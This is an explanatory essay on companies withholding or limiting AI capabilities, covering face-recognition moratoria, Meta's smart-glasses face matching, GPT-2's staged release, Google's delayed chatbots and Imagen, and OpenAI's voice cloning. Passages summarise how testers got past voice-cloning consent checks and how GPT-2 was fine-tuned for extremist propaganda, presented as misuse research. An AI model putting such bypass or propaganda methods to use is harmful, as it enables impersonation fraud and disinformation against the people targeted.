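IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had already shown that commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

IBM's announcement was the first and the broadest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He gave no date or event that would end the policy. The phrase "general purpose" left room for custom work, and in 2023 IBM won a British government contract to build a biometric system that would include face matching. The company said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was neither general purpose nor meant for mass surveillance.

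Amazon barred police from using Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for one year, hoping to give Congress enough time to pass rules. It made an exception for organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims. Congress did not act, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. Its terms of service apply the ban only to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and still allow searches for missing people. A Justice Department inventory published in 2024 listed an FBI project with Rekognition, though it did not show that the bureau was matching faces.

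Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling face recognition to American police departments and would not do so until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". His statement did not cover federal agencies or foreign police. In 2022 Microsoft limited its face recognition service to approved customers, and in 2024 it barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

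All three policies were still formally in place at those last reported dates. Microsoft had the clearest exit condition, but Congress had not passed the required law by mid-2026. Amazon set an end date but kept its moratorium in place when that date arrived. Both companies had asked for regulation when they announced their moratoria, and the lack of any left the moratoria open-ended.

The announcements did little to keep face recognition from the police, because Clearview and specialist suppliers kept selling it. The Department of Homeland Security was still paying Clearview years later. IBM and Microsoft also gave up fairly little revenue, since neither depended on police customers for this product. Amazon had more at stake because police in Oregon and elsewhere were already using Rekognition.

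### What biometric privacy law costs a company

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before face search was practical. Under the act, a company must get a person's consent before it collects a faceprint, fingerprint or voiceprint. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and damages reach $5,000 for an intentional or reckless violation.

Illinois has more than 12 million residents, so a face search company that deliberately took all their faceprints could in theory owe over $60 billion. Actual settlements have been far smaller. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about tagging friends, a much milder use than identifying strangers, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in a similar dispute. Hill has said that Facebook liked the idea of glasses that identify people but was "a little bit afraid that it might be illegal".

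Clearview argued in court that it was a Google for faces, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave it a right to collect and analyse public information. Judges refused to dismiss the cases. By Hill's account, the Illinois judge accepted that the company could copy public photographs and pay people to look through them, but not make faceprints without consent. Clearview then settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to sell its database to private companies or individuals. The law pushed Clearview towards selling to the police but did not shut it down.

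Privacy law of this kind restrains rich companies more than poor ones. Clearview could not afford a settlement on Facebook's scale. In 2025 a federal judge approved a deal that instead gave the plaintiffs a 23 percent stake in the company, an arrangement Meta could not expect. The plaintiffs will therefore gain more if Clearview prospers.

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had broken their privacy laws. It stopped doing business in Europe, but as of 2023 it had paid none of its fines, and regulators had not managed to get their citizens' faces removed from its database. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. PimEyes is harder for regulators to reach. Hill found that its headquarters were in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services in the Caribbean and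 its owner in the country of Georgia. But it lets people remove themselves from its results, which she thinks is partly an effort to avoid being shut down.

### Meta's smart glasses

In November 2021, nine months after the Illinois settlement received final approval, Facebook announced that it would turn off its tagging system and delete more than a billion faceprints. It kept the underlying code, according to SiliconANGLE. Mark Zuckerberg and other executives also considered face recognition for the company's first smart glasses that year but dropped it because of technical difficulties and privacy concerns, The Information reported. The company returned to the idea in early 2025, when regulators in Washington had become less aggressive.

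In May 2025 Meta's hardware division wrote a memo about when to launch the feature, which it called Name Tag. The memo proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns", according to *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses* (Carey, 2026). The division evidently saw public criticism as one of the main remaining obstacles. Meta had intended to try the feature first at a conference for visually impaired people but did not, according to *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* (ARY News, 2026).

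The New York Times revealed the memo on 13 February 2026. The same day, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, announced that it had asked the Federal Trade Commission and regulators in nine states to stop the plan. By then Meta had already begun putting the software on customers' phones.

On 4 June WIRED reported that the companion app for Meta's glasses, with more than 50 million downloads, had contained core parts of NameTag since January. One AI model found faces, another cropped them and a third turned them into biometric data to compare with faceprints on the phone. NameTag was switched off, but a May version of the app invited users to "remember the people you met" (Horne 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The app also had a folder for cropped pictures and faceprints of people it failed to recognise.

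Meta's replies were hard to reconcile. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said he could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist", and Bosworth called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". Another spokesman said the code was evidence only of exploration. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had examined the app and confirmed what WIRED found. On 5 June, one day after the report, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, counted this as a victory for the foundation but expected Meta to try again. Meta would not say whether it had planned the removal before the report, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

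In July Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still considering the feature. He said that blind people most often asked the company to tell them who was in the room, and that people with brain injuries wanted help remembering whom they were talking to. He described a tool for recognising people the wearer already knows, without a central database of faces (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). That would be closer to tagging friends than to Clearview's search engine, and the need is real. Its safety would depend on who is added to the phone's list of known faces and what happens to everyone else's. Meta had declined to answer WIRED's questions about whether it had already created the face profiles, how long it would keep strangers' data and whether any of that data would reach Meta's servers.

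People can already add face search to Meta's glasses without the company's help. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair to PimEyes and other search engines to automatically identify people they passed.

Meta also planned to release glasses without a camera in autumn 2026, amid concern about the cameras on its existing models, according to The Information's *Meta to Launch Camera-Free Smart Glasses Amid Mounting Privacy Concerns*. By early December, Meta was not known to have launched face recognition on any of its glasses, but it had not promised to withhold it.

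## Language and image models held back between 2019 and 2023

Besides face search, Google built two chatbots and an image generator that it withheld from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI, then a small research company, had withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and published it nine months later. Google held its chatbots back for about three years, then changed course within weeks of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. All these systems are weak by 2026 standards, but AI companies still use some of the methods they first tried when withholding them.

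### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers trained it on eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has written an article. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. Other attempts drifted off topic or described fires burning under water.

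OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

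OpenAI's plan to release GPT-2 gradually came three months after it announced the model. In February 2019 it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release", published the version with 355 million parameters and began sharing the two largest versions with selected research partners. It published the version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

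*Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which Shevlane interviewed several OpenAI staff, reports that they had more than one motive for holding the model back. Employees had played with early versions in 2018, and some urged colleagues not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and being startled by how good it was. But Cameron also described the decision as symbolic: "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" Competition affected the timing, because Google researchers had mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a related system in January 2019, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion before others started it.

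### What OpenAI measured between the stages

Withholding the larger models gave OpenAI time to study them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what the company and its partners found about whether readers believed the models' text, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers found articles written by GPT-2 credible. In their early experiments, a person chose the best of the model's attempts, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 percent of readers judged the chosen articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In the post announcing the release of GPT-2's 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

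In a later experiment, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories that continued the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

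| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories did slightly better. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the next largest model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Many noticed mistakes and explained them away because the story seemed plausible. But one reader of the 355-million-parameter model objected that its story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

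OpenAI gave the small gap between the two largest GPT-2 models as a reason to publish the full one. The reason had some merit, because people could already download the second largest. But comparing each model only with the one before it can make every step look minor, even if the steps add up to a large change. OpenAI did not say in advance what credibility score or amount of misuse would have stopped the release.

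Detection worked better in the laboratory than it would have on a website. A simple detector that compared the frequencies of words and word pairs correctly classified 88 percent of texts when the smallest model had written the fakes, but only 74 percent when the full model had, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by retraining another language model, reached about 95 percent. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 percent. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, a site with a million genuine posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Anyone could also make detection harder by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a chosen kind of text). When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76 percent.

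Fine-tuning could also make the model produce propaganda. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained versions on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the models soon picked up the vocabulary and positions of each. A detector from another laboratory caught few of these texts, but it almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred were reason to suspect an account.

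OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2 and found discussion of it but no working tools. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and press coverage of the February announcement seemed to have prompted most of the discussion, since it had declined by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs, but hardly any evidence about governments or organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe such groups well, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

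### How quickly others copied it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most did not publish their largest models. Hugging Face, a company known for open publishing, trained its own version soon after the February announcement and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. In about two months, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that specialised in news articles. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

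In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, nearly published his own copy of the full model, which OpenAI was withholding. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using computing time worth roughly $43,000 that Google had given him, and had announced that he would release it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him to explain how propagandists might use such a model, but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, then conceded to Leahy that releasing this particular model would do little harm. But he argued that AI researchers needed to get used to waiting when somebody raised a concern, because later systems would be more dangerous.

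This changed Leahy's mind immediately. He did not want to be the one to break the norm, and he criticised a culture whose rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". In *Addendum*, his note on the decision, he also conceded that his copy was weaker than the original. But he later co-founded EleutherAI, which began publishing its own large language models in 2021.

On 22 August, six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was still withholding. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's public code, trained the model on web pages they had collected themselves, and posted its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost of one training run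 at about $50,000. The whole project used around $500,000 of free computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it went on unnecessary experiments and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. The copy performed slightly worse than the original on most tests.

Salesforce, a business software company, published a model with 1.6 billion parameters in September and argued that voluntary moratoria by scientists were inadequate for governing misuse. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it wanted to complete its plan and leave a full test case for others. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

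Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious actors' access to a comparable model by four to seven months. Much of that delay depended on other groups' cooperation, because several had the capability well before August. Companies complied more reliably than students and universities. AI21, an Israeli start-up, thought OpenAI had overstated the danger but followed its schedule out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Nvidia published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but withheld the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane points out that companies can block a paper and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about the risks of publishing, whereas a university department has little power over what its researchers publish.

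Google was on both sides, since the team that supplied free computing to Leahy and the Brown students also helped Salesforce and the Grover project. Gokaslan's explanation was that Google benefited commercially, because its chips were for a while the easiest way to train large models and every published copy of GPT-2 advertised them. The team asked the Brown students to release their copy quietly.

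### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine learning scientist, accused it of using the claim as clickbait. Readers came away thinking that OpenAI had built something uniquely dangerous. The Next Web blamed much of this confusion on an email the company had sent to journalists, which was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general.

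Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, made a more detailed case against withholding GPT-2 in a post that Zeus News reproduces. He accepted that fake text posed a risk, and had produced convincing product reviews with a much simpler network in 2015. But he thought GPT-2 was ordinary progress that any of dozens of laboratories might match in a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. He was roughly right about how soon others could build similar models, but he did not foresee that most of those who did would also withhold them.

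Self-promotion is as hard to rule out here as it is with Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI benefited from the attention, but it also gave up the usual way researchers gain credit, which is to publish a model that others can use and cite. It saved no money by withholding a finished model. The decision therefore counts as restraint even if publicity was part of the motive.

OpenAI's better defence was that it was practising how to handle high-stakes research. Clark told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the field would need many historical examples of this, and that somebody had to create them. OpenAI's February announcement, published before the criticism, had already called the decision an experiment that might serve as a case study. Some sceptics accepted the point. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release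 did little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

A drawback of rehearsing on a weak system, however, is that people remember being warned of harm that did not follow. Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. He thought that forecasts of AI harms tended to come true eventually, but that people in the field had "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

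Falling training costs alone would eventually have ended the restraint on GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, and that he could train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI chose a restriction that is harder to undo. From 2020 it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access to the model, which brought in revenue and let OpenAI monitor how customers used it and end their access.

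### Google's chatbots

Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, had started it as a side project around 2018, according to Business Insider, and Noam Shazeer, a software engineer in Google's AI research unit, later joined him. Google invented a test in which people judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79 percent and humans 86 percent, VentureBeat reported.

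In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not offering a demonstration of its chatbot because it was still working on safety and bias. They said Google might release the trained model to researchers in the coming months, after weighing the risks and benefits. Inside Google, the team asked for a limited release like GPT-2's, but senior managers refused because they thought the chatbot fell short of the AI principles the company adopted in 2018, according to 9to5Google's (2023) summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. De Freitas and Shazeer also wanted to add the chatbot to Google Assistant, but executives again objected that it did not meet Google's standards for the "safety and fairness" of AI systems, Digital Trends reported.

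Google renamed the project LaMDA and presented it in May 2021 as a future part of Search, Assistant and its office software. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, about fifty times as many as Meena. Google still did not let the public use it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the two developers resigned after managers stalled the release. They founded a start-up, Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Google rehired both developers in 2024.

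Even employees' use of LaMDA caused trouble for Google. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the chatbot was sentient, and the company put him on leave. Two months later Google began letting small groups of outsiders try LaMDA in an app that limited them to a few set activities.

### Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Google withheld Imagen, a system that generated realistic pictures from written descriptions, for similar reasons. When it announced Imagen in May 2022, it published a paper but released no code or public demonstration. It said that people might misuse the system and that it had trained Imagen partly on images and captions collected from the web with little filtering, including pornography and racist slurs. Early tests also showed that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to follow stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

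About three months later Stability AI, a London start-up, released a rival called Stable Diffusion. To be cautious, it planned to let people use the model on its servers before it published the weights. But according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 study, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI officially published them the same month. People could then run the model on a home computer and switch off its safety filter. Stable Diffusion did not match Imagen in every respect, but it could make many of the fake and offensive pictures that Google had worried about.

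OpenAI had been gradually admitting people from a waiting list to DALL-E 2, its image generator. It dropped the list on 28 September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, and said that improvements to its filters had made this possible. The improvements were real, but losing users to a free competitor must have made further delay less attractive. Google moved much more slowly. It let a small number of people try a restricted version of Imagen that autumn and began offering the generator to cloud computing customers in 2023.

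### From the "code red" to Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and more than a million people signed up within days. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. According to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), employees said the leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

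They still needed the company's ethics staff to agree. Google scored each product's readiness for the public in several categories. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Products would still have to score 100 percent on child safety, but there might not be time to wait for perfection in other categories.

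Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and after journalists noticed, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, calling it an experiment. The release came more than three years after Google announced Meena and less than four months after ChatGPT launched.

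### Safety, reputation and search revenue

Google's concern about safety was probably sincere. Chatbots then often insulted people or stated falsehoods with confidence, and the company gave its staff the same reasons it gave the public. But its managers had other reasons to hesitate. Shazeer later said he thought large companies worried about launching a product that could say anything, and weighed the risks against the possible gains. They had also seen other companies' launches go wrong. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism over its errors.

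Search revenue gave Google a further reason to wait. More than half of its parent company's income came from advertisements beside search results, and people have less reason to look at a page of links when a chatbot answers their question directly. Each answer also required more computing power than an ordinary search. The evidence that this motive delayed LaMDA is circumstantial, though, because the reported reasons for refusing were safety and fairness. The role of search revenue in ending the delay is much clearer, because once people could put their questions to ChatGPT, Google risked losing their searches whether or not it released a chatbot.

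Google could have given an honest safety argument for changing its mind, since withholding a product prevents little harm once the public has an equivalent one. OpenAI had reasoned in much this way about the last version of GPT-2. But Stable Diffusion had weakened the safety case for withholding Imagen in the same way, and Google did not rush to release Imagen. It also went on withholding face search long after Clearview began selling it. Neither image generators nor face search threatened Google's main business. Concerns about safety and reputation were together enough to hold back a product when waiting did little harm to that business, but Google set most of them aside when waiting became a threat to it. The requirement on child safety was an exception, at least on paper.

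After ChatGPT's release, Google also became more secretive about its research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that scientists working on language models needed repeated reviews by senior staff before they could publish, and that some left because of the restrictions. Google withheld papers to keep competitors from using them, while it lowered the standards that had kept its chatbot from the public.

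## Voice cloning: previewed in 2024, later sold to selected customers

In March 2024 OpenAI announced a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it would not release the model widely. Several companies were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI could not keep the capability from the public. When it held back GPT-2 five years earlier, by contrast, other groups were still building their copies. By December 2025 OpenAI was selling a version of the voice model to selected customers.

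### How a short recording becomes a voice

The model, Voice Engine, turns text into speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that it learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would probably make when reading a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and style. To imitate someone new, a user supplies 15 seconds of that person's speech and the text to be read. Through a method called diffusion, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles that person reading the text.

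Cloning a voice is quick and cheap because the model doesn't need retraining for each speaker. It has already learned in training how voices vary, so the sample only has to indicate which voice to produce. Many people have posted a video with enough speech to clone their voice.

Some banks identify callers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint. A good clone can match the voiceprint, and customers cannot change their voices as they would a stolen password. Clones can also deceive relatives and colleagues. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

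### Voice Engine before the preview

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and at first tested it internally. In summer 2023 it began showing the technology to senior policymakers. ChatGPT began using the model to speak that September, and in November OpenAI offered developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. OpenAI had therefore deployed the model and withheld only the option for customers to supply a recording of their choice.

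OpenAI could clearly have sold voice cloning and had a commercial reason to do so. BGR, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI planned to open "Custom Voices" on 7 March 2024 to 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. It had already set prices when it postponed the launch. On 29 March it announced a preview instead, without letting anyone sign up. *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the preview.

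OpenAI said it waited because of the risk of misuse. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), it wrote that imitating voices carried serious risks, "especially top of mind in an election year". Voters in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake Joe Biden voice that January, about six weeks before the planned launch. The calls may explain the postponement, though that is a guess. The election cannot explain all of the delay, because OpenAI waited another year after the vote to widen access.

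During the preview, a small group of partners used the model. HeyGen, a video company, translated videos while keeping each speaker's voice, and Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used the soundtrack of a school project video to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Withholding the tool would deny this help to patients like her. A strict consent check can also exclude the people who need cloning most, since she could hardly have recorded a new sample.

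Partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voice came from AI. They were not allowed to impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, or to build ways for individual users to create their own voices. OpenAI monitored how partners used the model and put a watermark, a hidden signal, in the audio so that it could trace clips back to Voice Engine. Such a watermark does not help identify audio from a competitor's model.

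OpenAI also said that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. These conditions were more specific than the "strong privacy protections" that Google had required for face recognition. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and it said it might never release the technology widely.

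### Custom Voices: a relaxed restraint

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices. OpenAI marketed them to organisations that wanted a distinctive voice for customer support or a brand character, and limited them to "eligible customers", who had to go through its sales staff.

In its current guide for developers, OpenAI asks for two recordings to create a voice. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence declaring that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds, which must come from the same person. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices.

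The fixed sentence partly meets OpenAI's first condition. An impostor can't upload a speech or a podcast, because hardly anyone has been recorded saying those words. But an impostor could make the consent recording with another company's cloning tool, and that recording might well match a genuine sample of the victim. Much of the protection therefore depends on how carefully OpenAI vets its customers, and the guide doesn't explain what makes a customer eligible. It doesn't mention a no-go list either, although OpenAI may use one without saying so.

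OpenAI has relaxed the limits it placed on voice cloning in March 2024 but has not ended them. Vetted customers beyond the original few partners can now clone voices, with a consent check. This expansion is consistent with the plan OpenAI outlined in 2024, but the plan is incomplete because OpenAI has not opened cloning to the public or shown that both safeguards are in place.

OpenAI does let all its API customers create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. It tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person. This tool is much less useful for impersonation because it has no recording to copy.

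### What others withheld and what they sold

Meta and Microsoft held back more than OpenAI did. In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, which could imitate a speaker from two seconds of audio, but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. A year later Microsoft researchers reported that VALL-E 2 had matched human speech on two standard collections of recordings, using samples of a few seconds. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it into a product or widen access. Neither company named a test for when it would release its model. Both still published papers that gave other researchers part of the method, as Google had with face recognition.

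None of this kept voice cloning scarce. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Later that year Coqui, a German start-up, published the weights of XTTS, which needed about six seconds of audio. Anyone could download XTTS and run it at home, where no company could check consent or close an account. There was no replication lag if we count from OpenAI's announcement in March 2024, and a lag of only a few months if we count from late 2022, when OpenAI first had the model.

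By October 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was letting customers clone up to 30 voices for free from clips of up to two minutes. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the service is available only in the United States and not in Illinois, probably because that state's biometric privacy law covers voiceprints as well as faceprints. The instructions do not describe a consent recording like OpenAI's, though xAI may check consent at another stage.

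### The New Hampshire robocall and the consent checks

The fake Biden calls reached thousands of voters just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 and urged them not to vote. The political consultant who admitted to organising them was fined $6 million, NBC Miami reports.

American regulators acted quickly. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes the Federal Communications Commission's February 2024 ruling against AI-generated voices in robocalls. The ruling treats them as artificial voices under a 1991 law, so callers need the recipient's consent beforehand. It covers automated calls but does not require cloning companies to check whose voice a customer has uploaded. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to defraud someone by phone is already breaking other laws.

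The companies' own checks were weak. Huo's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), published two months after OpenAI's preview, described research in which some of the most popular tools let users imitate political leaders. A fuller test, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), found that four of the six companies had not taken basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning.

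Testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI required live audio for a first clone. The testers got past this by playing a recording, but the resulting clone was not convincing. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, which the testers noted they could fake with a different cloning tool. Claburn reports in The Register that four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the others charged nothing.

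By 2026 Speechify was asking people who cloned a voice to read a script aloud. But in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), written for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, testers report that Speechify did not check whether the recording matched the script. Users could also skip this step by uploading a file. Two and a half years after the New Hampshire robocall, the testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message word for word. They also had pre-set and cloned voices read scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail. The complaint is an advocacy document, but Speechify could easily disprove the test results if they were wrong.

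### How much fraud uses cloned voices

In 2025 Americans filed 22,364 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The FBI attributed just over $5 million of that to "distress" scams, the kind people most associate with voice cloning, in which criminals imitate a relative in an emergency. Business email scams involving AI, some of which use a cloned executive's voice to request a payment, cost over $30 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Some investment schemes also use fake celebrity voices, but the FBI does not count those separately.

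These figures are probably too low, because the FBI's analysts labelled a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, and someone deceived by a perfect clone may never learn that the voice was fake. Other figures are probably too high. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited by the Consumer Federation of America, but many impostors use no AI, and grandparent scams existed before voice cloning. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by McAfee, which sells security software, a quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced a voice-cloning scam. That result deserves little weight, because people cannot reliably tell whether a caller used a clone.

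Cloned voices have enabled fraud and at least one attempt to keep voters at home, but nobody has a good estimate of how often criminals use them.

### What the withholding achieved

OpenAI's restraint probably prevented little fraud, because a criminal who wanted a voice clone in 2024 could buy one for $5 or run XTTS for free. The best counterargument is that ChatGPT already had an enormous audience. A cloning button there would have reached people who would never have looked for a specialist tool, and some would have used it for pranks, bullying or revenge. Withholding it plausibly prevented some of this, but the effect is unmeasured and concerns casual misuse more than organised crime.

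The case for extra warning time is a little stronger. OpenAI briefed policymakers months before the robocall, and in its preview it urged banks to stop using voices to authenticate customers. But the public had already seen what was possible from ElevenLabs' product, and the Federal Communications Commission acted on robocalls seven weeks before the preview. The advice to banks did not fully work either. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to move large sums. OpenAI could give banks a reason to change their systems but could not make them do it. Visar Berisha, a researcher at Arizona State University, told IT Brew that he expected the burden of protection to fall on individual consumers, as it does in the advice Arshad reported in October 2026 that every family should agree on a safe word.

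OpenAI most clearly benefited from the delay. It avoided supplying the voice for a fake call in an election year, and it kept earning money from preset voices. It may still have been sincere about the risks, and the delay did lose it sales to competitors. But voice cloning was a side business, so OpenAI lost little by giving up those sales, as Google had by giving up face search.

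## Military uses of AI: refusals that were dropped and one that was punished

A company can also sell an AI system but refuse particular uses of it, as Amazon did when it barred police from using its face recognition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all set limits on military work, though Google and OpenAI later removed their broadest ones. Anthropic kept two, which barred the American military from using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

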